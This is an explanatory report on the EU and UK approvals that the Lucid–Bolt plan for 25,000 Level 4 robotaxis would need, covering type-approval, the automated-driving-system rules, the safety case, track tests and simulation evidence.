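# European approvals for the Lucid–Bolt plan to run Level 4 robotaxis

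## What Lucid and Bolt announced, and the permissions it requires

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Customers usually book one through a phone app. Companies in the United States and China have sold such rides for several years, and the first European services have now opened. No single permit in European law covers a robotaxi service, so an operator needs permissions from several authorities. Some apply EU law and others apply national or city rules, and each examines a different thing: the car, its driving system, the streets where it will run, or the business that sells the rides.

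On 17 September 2026 Lucid, a Californian maker of electric cars, and Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, announced a plan to put at least 25,000 driverless Lucid cars on Bolt's network in European cities. That fleet would be far larger than any robotaxi company now runs in Europe. The plan would need all of these permissions.

### The plan

Bolt's platform has more than 200 million customers and 4.5 million drivers and couriers, in over 850 cities and 50 countries, according to *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe* (Lambert, 2026). Its ride-hailing business mostly connects passengers with drivers who bring their own cars. Under the Lucid plan, Bolt intends to own and operate the driverless fleet, so it would take on legal duties that a booking platform can often leave to its drivers.

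Each company has assigned the work to a specialised unit. Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions will set the requirements for the vehicle, the software and safety, build depots and other fleet infrastructure, and negotiate with cities. Lucid Technologies, a new division, combines the carmaker's work on AI, driver assistance and autonomy. Together they plan to develop an "ADS-ready" vehicle. The term, which has no legal standing, means a car designed from the start to take an automated driving system. The car will use Lucid's Midsize platform, the common base for a family of smaller, cheaper models that Lucid has yet to launch. The partners expect to fit it with Nvidia's Hyperion, a standard set of computers and sensors for self-driving vehicles.

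Bolt wants 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035, and Lucid, one of several suppliers, would provide a quarter of them. Browning (2026), in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe*, lists Bolt's earlier agreements: one with the carmaker Stellantis in December 2025, another in June 2026 with Stellantis and the Chinese driving-software company Pony.ai for tests in Luxembourg, and a partnership with Nvidia. The Lucid deal is larger than any of these.

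### What the partners have left open

Press reports differed on how firm the commitment is. Browning wrote that Bolt "has agreed to deploy" the cars, while the companies' release, which appeared in Spanish as Europa Press' *Lucid y Bolt se asocian para desarrollar e implementar movilidad autónoma* (2026), presents the 25,000 vehicles as Bolt's objective. The release's description seems more accurate, since Holloway (2026), in *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain*, reported on the day of the announcement that the deal did not yet include a firm order.

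The September Reuters report, which ran as Claims Journal's *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026), contains no price, payment by either side, delivery dates or list of cities beyond "major European cities". Lucid's older robotaxi deal, with Uber in the United States, was more specific from the start. When Uber committed to 20,000 Lucid cars in July 2025, it also invested $300 million in Lucid and named Nuro as the supplier of the driving software. Uber has since raised its commitment to at least 35,000 vehicles.

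The Bolt plan had no software supplier until 21 October, when Bolt chose Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack, which interprets what the sensors detect and decides how the car should move. Lambert (2026) points out in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that Hyperion cannot drive a car by itself, so the September plan included nothing that could drive the car. Nvidia and Bolt will adapt the software to European roads, and Bolt plans to use it in other makers' cars too.

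Bolt intends to start in Madrid, sending cars there in 2027 to collect driving data, with Germany and France as the next markets. The Madrid cars will carry no passengers at first, and even the data collection still needs approval from regulators. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* reports that Germany will follow once the Madrid phase has proved successful, and gives a start date for collecting data but none for carrying passengers. Permission to test is also separate from the approvals that a commercial fleet needs. EU law allows manufacturers to run prototypes on public roads in a test programme without full vehicle approval, so permission to gather data in Madrid would show little about whether an authority will later approve the production car.

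That production car does not exist yet. About six weeks before the September announcement, Lucid delayed its first Midsize model, the Cosmos, to 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026) records that Lucid narrowed the date to the second half of that year in its November results. Lucid also reported $3.75 billion of available funds in those results, after a larger loan from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and expects this money to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. That leaves little room for a second delay. Bolt has not said which Lucid model will go to Madrid, but if work there starts early in 2027, it can hardly be a production Cosmos.

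Lucid would also have to build cars much faster than it does now. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that it made 2,954 cars in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Bolt's 25,000 cars would take Lucid's entire output for more than two years. Output was unusually low that quarter because Lucid had cut one of its two factory shifts in June and was selling off stock. But even at the second-quarter rate of roughly 4,800 cars, Bolt's cars would take all of Lucid's output for more than a year, and Uber is also waiting for 35,000.

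### Level 4, driving systems and type-approval

The partners describe the future car as designed for Level 4. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself but may require the person to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over. If it cannot continue a trip, it must bring itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Level 5 would remove the set conditions, so the car could drive anywhere a competent person could.

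An automation level describes what the developer designed the system to do. No authority awards it, and announcing a Level 4 car gives a manufacturer no right to run one. EU vehicle law uses its own category, the "fully automated vehicle", which moves without driver supervision.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving while switched on. In the Lucid car, this would be Hyperion's sensors and computers, the Alpamayo software, and the connections through which they control the steering and brakes. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. Every Level 4 car has an ODD, and a broader one makes the car much more useful.

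Type-approval is an authority's certificate that a vehicle type, or a system in it, meets the technical rules, so nobody has to test every unit built. The framework law in force is Regulation (EU) 2018/858. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state, and a testing organisation appointed by that authority, called a technical service, examines the design and sample vehicles. If the type passes, the manufacturer can build it in series and issue a certificate of conformity with each car. Registration offices across the EU rely on that document. Approval of a complete vehicle is called whole-vehicle type-approval.

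Suppose a car can drive itself only in one district of Madrid, at no more than 50 km/h, and not in snow or thick fog. The sensors, computers and software are its ADS. The district, speed limit and weather conditions make up its ODD. The car is Level 4 because nobody has to take over within those limits, even though it cannot drive itself on the motorway to Toledo. It has to refuse a trip to Toledo, and it has to stop safely if thick fog forms during a ride. An approval authority would examine whether the system drives safely within these limits and detects when it is about to leave them. If the manufacturer later wanted to raise the top speed to 80 km/h, it would have to give the authority new evidence, because the first certificate was based on tests at no more than 50 km/h.

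### The chain of permissions

In the EU, the plan needs four kinds of permission before a Bolt customer can pay for a ride.

| Permission | Who decides | Likely applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the car | The approval authority of one EU member state, such as Germany's KBA, with tests by a technical service | Lucid, as manufacturer |
| Approval of its driving system | An approval authority of the same kind, under EU rules specific to ADS | Lucid, with evidence from Nvidia |
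| Permission to drive without a human in a given area | A national or regional transport or road authority | Bolt, as owner and operator; in some countries the manufacturer as well |
| Licence to carry paying passengers | Usually a city, district or regional licensing office | Bolt, or a licensed fleet company that works with it |

An EU whole-vehicle certificate for a driverless car has to include approval of the driving system, so one authority may handle the first two permissions in a single procedure. They have separate rows because the examinations differ. The first covers requirements for any new car, such as brakes, lights, crash protection and electrical safety. In the second, the authority has to judge how software will behave in traffic, relying heavily on the developer's own evidence.

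Permissions further down the table require more separate decisions. One approval of the car and one of its driving system can serve the whole EU, although the EU limits registrations of each type approved this way to 1,500 a year. Permission to drive without a human comes country by country, and often area by area within a country. Passenger licences can be more local still. If Bolt spread its fleet over ten cities in four countries, it might need two EU approvals, four or more permissions to drive without a human, and up to ten passenger licences. It could also have approved cars and a licence in one city while the neighbouring city was still considering its application.

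### Why EU approval of the car is not enough

Type-approval is product law, intended to create a single market in vehicles. Once one member state has approved a type, the others may not refuse to register it because they would have preferred a different design. National traffic law, not type-approval, determines who or what may drive the car on a public road. Legislators wrote it on the assumption that every moving car has a human driver with a licence and legal duties. A country that wants driverless cars has to change those rules or make an exception to them, and EU countries have done so at different speeds and in different ways.

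The EU's regulation on driving systems, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, keeps this division. Its preamble leaves member states free to regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate in traffic and how safely they operate in local transport services. It also does not require them to designate areas or routes for such vehicles. So Lucid could hold a valid EU certificate and Bolt could register the cars in a country that had no procedure for letting them operate without a driver. Bolt could then put human drivers in dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or the driving system can drive, but it could not use cars without a steering wheel.

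The EU leaves the rules for selling taxi and private-hire rides largely to its member states. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this in December 2017, in a case that a Barcelona taxi association had brought against Uber. Uber argued that it was only a digital intermediary and could rely on the EU's freedom to provide services. The court held that Uber's service, which linked non-professional drivers with passengers, was a transport service, so member states could set the conditions for it. Bolt would find Uber's argument even harder to make, because it intends to own and run the cars itself. It will also need whatever licence each place requires, including where the licensing rules are still written for human drivers.

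### The United Kingdom

Bolt already offers rides in London and other British cities, so a plan for "Europe" could well include them, though neither company has named a British city. An EU approval would not be enough in Great Britain, where EU vehicle-approval law stopped applying at the end of 2020. New models there need approval under a British scheme run by the Vehicle Certification Agency. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's vehicle-approval rules under the post-Brexit trade arrangements.

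Britain has its own self-driving law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with separate procedures for authorising a vehicle, licensing the company that operates it and permitting passenger services. Lucid could reuse much of its EU test evidence in a British application, but it would be applying to different authorities under a different law, and a refusal or delay in either the EU or Britain would not bind the other.

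## Who applies, and how the car itself is approved

Self-driving cars go through the same basic approval procedure as other cars, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018).

### Choosing an authority and preparing the file

A manufacturer may apply in any member state, regardless of where its offices or factories are, but it may apply only once for each type, and to only one authority. If that authority refuses approval, or the manufacturer withdraws the application before a decision, it cannot apply for the same type in another country. Renaming the car does not avoid this rule, because an authority must reject the new application unless the changes are large enough to create a new type. Lucid would therefore be wise to discuss the driving system with an authority before it formally applies.

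Lucid also needs a representative established in the EU, because the company that makes its cars is American. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lists *LUCID USA, INC* in its register with an address in Newark, California.

Each authority designates its own technical services. In practice the manufacturer hires one of them, so Lucid's choice of authority limits which ones it can hire.

The application includes an information folder with a standard description of the car, along with drawings, photographs and technical data. Lucid can get certificates for the brakes, lights and other systems one at a time and then apply for approval of the whole car. It can also ask the authority to certify everything at once, or combine the two methods. The technical requirements are the same in each case.

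The authority and the technical service may also demand access to any software and algorithms they consider necessary, and documents explaining how the developer designed them. That could include the Nvidia software that drives the car, so Lucid would need the right to provide it.

### Tests, factory checks and registration

The technical service tests cars that represent the type. Where a rule sets a range of test conditions, the service may choose any value within the range, which makes it harder to tune a car for one known test. Simulation can replace some physical tests if the manufacturer asks and the authority agrees.

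Before granting approval, the authority also checks the manufacturer's arrangements for building every car to the approved design, known as "conformity of production". The Swedish Transport Agency's *Conformity of Production* (2022), a compliance statement unrelated to Lucid, shows that this involves assessing quality systems and control plans. The checks continue after approval, with samples taken at the factory at least every three years unless a specific rule sets another frequency. If production no longer matches the approved type, the authority must either make the manufacturer correct it or withdraw the approval.

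The authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type that presents a serious risk to safety, even if it meets all the applicable requirements. It must also send its reasons and evidence to the other member states and the European Commission. This duty probably matters more for a driverless car than for an ordinary one, because technical rules cannot cover everything that software might do in traffic.

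Since 5 July 2026, manufacturers of approved cars have had to supply each certificate of conformity as electronic data and no longer have to provide a paper copy. The European Union's (2024) certificate templates include a line stating whether a vehicle is non-automated, automated or fully automated. Member states must register approved cars, subject to the small-series limit on numbers and to safeguard procedures for dangerous or non-compliant vehicles.

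The approval covers only the design described in the file. The manufacturer must report any change in the recorded details to the authority that granted the approval. For a minor change, the authority reissues the relevant pages. If the change requires new tests, the authority can extend the approval. If the change is too large for an extension, the manufacturer must apply for a new approval.

### The approvals Lucid already holds

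Lucid has EU whole-vehicle approvals for both of its current models, the Air saloon and the Gravity SUV. The approval numbers show that Sweden granted them. *Autorapport (gratis versie) Lucid Motors Air* (2026), a data sheet for a car registered in the Netherlands, gives the Air's approval number as E5, 2018/858, 00070 and 07. E5 is the code for Sweden, whose approval authority is the Swedish Transport Agency. SwissCarInfo's *LUCID Air* lists an earlier version of the same approval.

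The second part of the number shows that this is a full approval. A small-series approval would have "KS18/858" there, under the numbering rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/683* (2020). The last part counts extensions. An Air registered in February 2023 had extension 01, according to *Autorapport (gratis versie) Lucid Motors Air* (2024), so Sweden extended the approval six more times in a little over three years, and such frequent changes are normal even for a car with a human driver.

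Lucid was free to apply elsewhere. Electrify News' *Lucid Begins European Deliveries of the Air Sedan* places the company's European headquarters in Amsterdam, but Lucid did not use the Dutch authority.

Neither approval will cover the car planned for Bolt. Cars of one type must share, among other things, the same manufacturer and the essential parts of the body structure. The Gravity already has a separate approval, numbered 00478 in *Autorapport (gratis versie) Lucid Motors Lucid Gravity* (2026). In a company release carried by AAP, Lucid describes the Midsize platform as "engineered from the ground up", so cars built on it will need new approvals. Lucid can choose a different authority for these and reuse certificates for any components that carry over.

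### Whom the law treats as the manufacturer

The European Union's framework regulation defines the manufacturer as the person or company responsible for all aspects of the approval and for conformity of production, whether or not they take part in every stage of design and construction. Nvidia would not become the car's manufacturer just because its software does the driving, nor would Bolt by specifying the car and owning the fleet.

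Long after the sale, the manufacturer must still investigate complaints, correct or recall cars that do not comply, and tell the authorities about serious risks. Only an employee with the power to bind the manufacturer legally may sign its certificates of conformity. The partners can agree by contract which of them pays for a recall, but the authority will still hold the manufacturer responsible.

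Bolt could also acquire these duties without applying for anything. An importer or distributor counts as the manufacturer if it puts cars into service under its own name or trademark, or if it modifies them so that they may no longer comply. Bolt could fall under this rule if it imported approved Lucid cars and then installed its own version of the driving software.

It is not yet clear how much of that software will be Bolt's. When the Nvidia partnership began in March, Bolt said it would train and adapt the models on its own fleet data while keeping "full control over our data and technology", according to *Bolt and Nvidia partner on AI foundation for scaling AVs in Europe* (Awan, 2026). But heise's *Bolt relies on Nvidia technology for robotaxis* described the deal as a way for Bolt to enter the market without developing the underlying technology itself. An authority will want to know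 whose engineers can explain a dangerous manoeuvre and change the code that caused it.

### Three ways to divide the responsibility

**Lucid applies for everything.** This is the simplest arrangement for an authority because one company is responsible for the brakes, steering and driving software. If a car brakes too late, the authority can demand a remedy from Lucid without first establishing which supplier was at fault. Lucid also has experience of EU approval and already controls the design and the factory.

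However, Lucid would be legally responsible for a driving system developed by its customer and its customer's supplier. It would need access to their code and test results, and the right to block changes that might invalidate the approval. It would also be responsible for recalls when it has little money to spare. Bolt, in turn, would depend on Lucid, because every software change affecting the approval would have to go through Lucid's file. Bolt also wants to use the software in other manufacturers' cars, and each of those manufacturers would have to take on the same responsibility.

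**The software company completes Lucid's car.** Under multi-stage approval, one manufacturer gets approval for a base vehicle and another for the finished one. Companies that turn vans into ambulances or motorhomes use this route. The base can be an incomplete vehicle or a complete car that the second company modifies. The second application must include the base vehicle's certificate and full details of every change.

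This would let Lucid supply one base car for several driving systems. That could be useful because Uber plans to use Midsize cars with Nuro's software, and *Lucid Eyes Rolling Out Gravity SUVs As Robotaxis On Uber In Europe* (Ashraf, 2026) reports that Lucid, Uber and Nuro are also preparing to enter European markets. Lucid would remain responsible for the base car, and the software company for whatever it added or modified.

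The division is harder to maintain in a robotaxi than in a motorhome. Driving software has to control the steering and brakes, and the car needs backups in case either fails. If the software company altered those systems to allow this, it would become responsible for them as well. Nvidia, which normally supplies carmakers, would then have to act as a vehicle manufacturer itself and handle production checks, certificates of conformity and recalls.

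**Bolt takes on the manufacturer's duties.** Bolt could complete Lucid's base car itself, or apply for the whole car and have Lucid build it under contract. It would then decide when to submit software changes, and could reuse some of its evidence and procedures if it put the same software into another make of car. As the operator, it would probably be the first to learn of any faults. As an Estonian company, it would not need an EU representative.

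Bolt has no record as a carmaker. It would have to build an organisation to handle approvals and recalls, and convince an authority that it could control production in factories it does not own. If it applied for approval of the whole car, it would also be responsible for Lucid's crash structure and battery, so it seems more realistic for Bolt to complete a base car.

The partners' announcements do not name an applicant. Lucid seems the most likely applicant for the first cars, because the partners plan to build an "ADS-ready" car rather than convert a finished one. Multi-stage approval would make more sense later, if Bolt had a mature driving system to install in several makes of car.

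### With or without a steering wheel

Lucid has shown Lunar, a two-seat robotaxi concept without a steering wheel, based on its Midsize platform. Executives later said Lunar was not in active, dedicated development, according to Particle News' *Lucid Unveils Lunar Robotaxi Concept and Midsize SUV Platform, Sets Autonomy Timeline*. The Bolt car is therefore more likely to be a dual-mode version of one of the Midsize SUVs, although the partners have not confirmed this.

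Dual mode has advantages for a first fleet. The car can carry passengers with a human driver where driverless operation is not yet legal, and it can collect data. Staff can also drive it around a depot or move it when the driving system cannot. A car without manual controls has more room inside and no wheel or pedals for passengers to interfere with, but staff need another way to move it when the system fails.

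A dual-mode car still has to meet rules written for human drivers. For example, the small-series requirements amended by *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), in force since June, call for a system that warns distracted drivers. This requirement applies in manual mode but not in fully automated mode.

Steering and braking raise a similar problem. EU approval relies on UN Regulation No 79 for steering and No 13-H for passenger car brakes, both of which were written with a human driver in mind. The established text of 13-H requires the driver to be able to apply the main brakes from the driving seat without letting go of the steering control. Regulation 79 requires the driver to be able to override steering assistance functions. A dual-mode car can meet these requirements in manual mode with an ordinary wheel and pedals, while the ADS rules cover its behaviour when the system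 is driving.

A car without controls cannot meet those clauses as written and needs rules that adapt or remove them for automated vehicles. UN experts have been revising older vehicle regulations to do this, so Lucid would have to agree with its approval authority on which versions and adaptations apply before finalizing the design.

If a rule still prevented approval, Lucid could request an exemption for new technology. It would have to identify the conflict and present test results proving at least an equivalent level of safety. The authority could then grant provisional approval for its own country while the Commission considered EU-wide authorisation. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, says a majority of member states can make such an exemption valid across the EU. Without a majority, other countries can each decide whether to accept it.

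This route can be slow. RDW tested Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than a year and a half before granting it a provisionally valid approval in the Netherlands, even though that system requires a driver to remain in control. Dual mode looks like the safer choice for a fleet that Bolt wants to start soon.

### What can be prepared before the software is ready

Lucid could have worked on much of the car's approval file in the five weeks before Bolt chose Nvidia's software, but not on the parts that depend on how the car drives itself.

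| Part of the file | Can Lucid prepare it without a software supplier? |
|---|---|
| Crash protection, battery safety, lights and tyres | Mostly yes, though roof sensors and extra computers can change the car's weight and shape |
| Factory quality controls | Yes for the ordinary car; it must add checks for the driving system later |
| Steering and brakes | Yes for manual driving; the backups and the connection to the ADS depend on the software |
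| Description of the ADS and its ODD | Only in outline |
| Safety evidence and driving tests for the ADS | No, because they must relate to the system that will go into the car |

Now that Nvidia has been chosen, in October, the engineers can settle how the software connects to the car. The last two rows remain incomplete because Nvidia and Bolt have yet to adapt the software to European roads. The technical service must test cars that represent the type, so the partners need a stable version of the software before the results can support an approval.

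Lucid could seek approval for a human-driven Midsize car first and add the robotaxi later, so that software delays would not hold up the crash and battery tests. But each type can have only one EU approval, so Lucid should ask the authority early whether the robotaxi would count as a version of the same type, a new type or a later stage of a multi-stage approval.

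## How the driving system is approved under EU rules

A separate EU law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), covers the part of the approval file that had to wait for a software supplier. The law has been in force since September 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it with effect from 24 March 2026, and the rules below are those now in force.

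### The use a robotaxi falls under

The regulation applies to fully automated vehicles in three uses. The first is carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area. The second, called hub-to-hub, is running along a predefined route between fixed end points, as an airport shuttle might. The third is automated parking, which most of the 2026 amendment covers.

A city robotaxi fits the predefined-area use because its passengers choose where to get in and out. Both dual-mode cars and cars without a steering wheel qualify. A car meant to drive itself anywhere in Europe would fit none of the three uses.

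The manufacturer defines the operating area as part of the system's operational design domain (ODD). The approval certificate records the ODD, the system's maximum speed, and the countries and specific areas where the manufacturer has declared that the system complies with local traffic rules. This limits the practical use of an EU-wide approval. If Lucid obtained a certificate for Madrid, Germany would have to recognise it, but the system would still need an assessment against German traffic rules before the cars could drive themselves in Munich. Lucid would probably also have to ask the authority to extend the certificate.

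The approval also ties the software to a particular type of car. Two vehicles belong to different types if they differ in features that significantly affect how the driving system performs. The manufacturer must show in the file where each sensor sits, what material surrounds it and how far its angle may vary, and must report any change. Bolt will therefore probably need a separate approval for each make of car that uses Nvidia's software, even if much of the evidence can be reused.

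### What the system must be able to do

Within its ODD, the system must handle the whole driving task. It must keep safe speeds and distances, obey the traffic rules of the country it is in, and respond to road works, emergency vehicles and police officers directing traffic. It must also anticipate danger, for example by slowing down near a pedestrian who might step into the road. When it turns into a street, it should not normally make traffic with priority slow down. If heavy traffic makes this unavoidable, the system must give the other driver at least 1.5 seconds to react and not force them to brake harder than 3 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

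If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer to avoid it or reduce the harm. The regulation forbids it from weighing people's lives by personal characteristics or putting its passengers' lives above those of people outside. After a crash, the car must stop, and it can drive on only once its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that it is safe.

The system must monitor itself for faults. It may keep driving after a minor fault, but must bring the car to a minimal risk condition if it can no longer do all of the driving. The same applies at the edge of the ODD. The system must recognise rain, snow, fog, poor light, missing road markings and the boundary of its area, and it should anticipate these limits early enough to find a good place to stop.

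In such a stop, the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and choose the safest place it can reach. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. Harder braking is acceptable after a severe failure. The car may move off again only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

Passengers must be able to make the car stop and to get out once it has stopped. If the safety concept includes remote staff, passengers must be able to call them by audio and video. The staff need camera views of the cabin and the surroundings, and must be able to open powered doors. Beyond that, they can only ask the car to stop, change its route, or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, they can also ask the system to move the car to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. They may not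 drive the car themselves, so Bolt could not use this approval for a service that relied on remote driving.

People inside a dual-mode car face a similar restriction, because the car may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary. In a test car, a safety driver normally takes the wheel in motion when something goes wrong, but an employee riding in the approved car could only request a stop. Bolt therefore could not run its first months of commercial service like supervised tests, with a safety driver ready to take over while the car is moving.

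If a car has no manual controls, the regulation allows a member of staff to steer it by remote control in a depot or after a breakdown. The car can go no faster than 6 km/h, and the staff member must stay within 10 metres and keep it in direct view.

### A cut-in, worked through

Most of these requirements are general, but the European Commission attached numbers to some of the most dangerous situations. One is a cut-in, when another road user moves into the robotaxi's lane just ahead of it. The rule uses "time to collision", which is the gap between the two divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The robotaxi must avoid a crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is at least:

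**v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2**

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and β is the robotaxi's maximum deceleration, which is 6 m/s² for a car whose passengers wear seat belts. The system has 0.1 seconds to start braking (ρ), and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full force (τ). The first term is the time to collision the car would need if it could brake at full force immediately. The other two add the delay before braking starts and half the time the brakes take to reach full force.

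Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a cyclist doing 15 km/h pulls out around a parked van. The gap closes at 35 km/h, or 9.7 m/s, so the threshold is 9.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15, which is about 1.06 seconds, or a gap of a little over 10 metres. If the cyclist pulls out 12 metres ahead, the robotaxi must avoid hitting them. At 8 metres, it is no longer required to avoid the collision but must still try to limit the harm. A human driver who took one second to react would close nearly all of that 10-metre gap before braking.

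Time is measured from when the cyclist is more than 30 cm into the robotaxi's lane, and the rule applies only if the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The threshold rises with closing speed, to 1.41 seconds at 50 km/h. It is 3.05 seconds for a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, because hard braking could throw them across the cabin. Such a vehicle therefore has to avoid fewer sudden cut-ins.

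At speeds up to 60 km/h, the robotaxi must avoid hitting a pedestrian in clear view who crosses the road at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person, such as a parked van, the robotaxi only has to reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h could meet this requirement and still hit someone at 30 km/h. The general duty to anticipate danger therefore matters more for hidden pedestrians than the braking rule, because a car that has already slowed beside parked vans may not hit anyone.

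### The safety case

The assessment starts with documents in which the manufacturer describes the system's parts, functions and limits, and explains its safety concept, meaning the measures that keep the car safe. The concept must cover failures, such as a broken sensor, and cases where nothing has broken but the system interprets sensor data incorrectly, such as when low sun dazzles a camera.

The file has three levels of confidentiality. A short information document becomes part of the approval. The authority keeps a longer technical package for at least ten years after production ends. The most sensitive analysis stays on the manufacturer's premises, where inspectors can read it. This should make Nvidia more willing to share details of its software, but if Lucid applies as manufacturer, Lucid would have to keep the material and open it for inspection.

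Much of the file concerns scenarios, the traffic situations used to judge the system. The regulation sets a minimum list, including the cut-ins and crossings above, and the manufacturer must add others to cover the foreseeable dangers in its own ODD. Experts devise some of these by working out what could go wrong, and others come from recorded driving. For Madrid, engineers would first list the area's roads, weather and road users, then work out how each road user might behave and how the car should respond. They would turn "a motorcycle passes between lanes of slow traffic" into many precise versions, with different speeds, distances and light. The data Bolt intends to collect there in 2027 could supply realistic values, but the manufacturer should not limit itself to what its cars have recorded.

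The manufacturer also has to analyse hazards in two ways. It starts from a possible accident, such as hitting a pedestrian at night, and traces the faults or misjudgements that could cause it. It also starts from individual faults, such as a dirty camera or a lost data connection, and works out what each could lead to. The analysis has to include misuse by passengers, mistakes by remote staff and poor maintenance, so the manufacturer needs to know how Bolt will run the service as well as how Nvidia's software works.

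EU rules require that the driving system pose no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more risk than a human-driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service and in the same conditions. The manufacturer must show this for the system overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. A system that caused fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers but hit more cyclists would therefore fail, even if total crashes fell.

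The authority spot-checks this work, rather than repeating all of it, to see whether the argument is logical, whether the engineers built what the documents describe and whether the tests cover enough scenarios. The assessors must be competent in the main industry standards for faults in vehicle electronics and for systems that misjudge their surroundings.

### The safety management system and the 2026 supplier clause

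The authority also examines the manufacturer, whose safety management system must cover design, testing, fault tracking and repair, software releases, staff training, and the monitoring of cars in use. Auditors check that employees follow these procedures. The manufacturer must also arrange regular internal audits, for example every two years, by people independent of the work.

If the manufacturer passes the audit, it receives a certificate valid for up to three years. Lucid would need this certificate before it could obtain the driving-system approval. KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists the certificate among the conditions for an application in Germany. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, can act as the technical service for the audit and write the expert reports that KBA needs.

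The certificate still matters after the cars enter service. The authority can check the company at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not correct immediately. If the certificate lapses or is withdrawn, the authority must treat this as a change to the vehicle approval and can then withdraw that approval too. A failing in Lucid's organisation could therefore endanger the whole fleet's approval even if no car had a technical defect.

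Until this year, point 5.7 of the audit rules required the manufacturer to make suitable arrangements with its suppliers so that their safety management met most of the requirements that apply to its own. In March, the European Commission widened the clause to cover any organisation involved in the development, manufacture or "in-use deployment" of the driving system, including service providers. The manufacturer can meet this requirement through contracts, clearly defined interfaces or a quality management system.

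The old wording covered Nvidia, but it would have been unclear whether it covered Bolt, which is Lucid's customer. The new wording covers Bolt both because it will help adapt the software and because it will run the cars. Lucid would need to show that Bolt has trained staff, documented procedures, internal audits, and a reliable way to pass on safety problems. For instance, if remote staff in Madrid noticed cars repeatedly stopping at the same junction, their report would have to reach the engineers who could change the code.

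It is less clear how much of Bolt's daily work the clause covers. It lists deployment as a covered activity but exempts "vehicle related aspects" such as operation and decommissioning from one of the requirements. An authority might concentrate on Bolt's safety organisation and leave depot routines to the operating manual, which the manufacturer must submit with its application and the authority attaches to the certificate. The manual sets out the maintenance, staffing and operating limits that the car needs to be safe. If it required someone to clean the sensors every day, Bolt would have to plan its depots around that.

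The wider clause leaves responsibility with the manufacturer, so if Lucid applies, it will need contracts that let it inspect both how Bolt runs the service and how Nvidia develops the software.

### Tests on the track and the road

The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. It leaves out a scenario only if it cannot occur within the ODD. A Madrid car that never uses motorways would skip the tests for slip roads and toll stations. The following tests are among those relevant to a city robotaxi:

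| Test | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | The car drives for at least five minutes, with a vehicle ahead swerving and another close alongside | Track |
| Crossing the road | A dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h | Track |
| Turning right | The car crosses the path of a cyclist travelling in the same direction | Track |
| Harmless object | The car meets something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid, and must not brake harder than 5 m/s² | Track |
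| Hard braking ahead | The vehicle in front brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more | Track |
| Hidden obstacle | The vehicle in front swerves away and reveals a stationary car, a pedestrian or a blocked lane | Track |
| Junctions and roundabouts | The car deals with different priorities, with and without traffic lights | Road |
| Local rules and road works | The car responds to speed limits, police instructions and temporary signs | Road |

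The authority chooses the speeds, angles and positions. Testers also create faults, for example by sending false signals to a component, and take the car to the limits of its ODD to see whether it stops correctly. They can also check what happens when the remote operator does not answer.

A car can also fail by being too cautious. The tests must confirm that it does not disrupt traffic, for instance by blocking a lane with repeated minimal risk manoeuvres. This constrains the design, because a developer could otherwise avoid many difficult decisions by making the car stop whenever it was uncertain.

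Even a long test programme covers only a small share of the conditions a car will meet in service. The manufacturer must satisfy the authority by other means that the car will remain under control in untested conditions that could occur within the ODD. A wider ODD makes this harder. Lucid could first apply for a small area and good weather and widen the ODD later, but Bolt would have to refuse more rides until then.

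### When a simulation counts as evidence

Computer simulation can run thousands of versions of a scenario, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people. The European Commission allows simulation as supporting evidence for an approval, but not as a replacement for the minimum set of physical tests.

The authority must judge whether the simulation is credible before relying on its results. The manufacturer has to document every version of the tools, the data behind them, the assumptions in them and the competence of the people who use them. It checks the code for errors, finds out which inputs affect the results most, and then compares simulated runs with real ones.

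For example, engineers could stage the cut-in described above on a track and recreate it on a computer. If the simulated car started braking 0.1 seconds earlier than the real one, with the gap closing at 50 km/h, the simulation would overstate the remaining gap by 1.4 metres. The engineers would need to correct the model or add a safety margin to every result that depended on it. They would also have to repeat the comparison in other conditions, since a camera model that is accurate on a dry afternoon may be wrong on a wet night.

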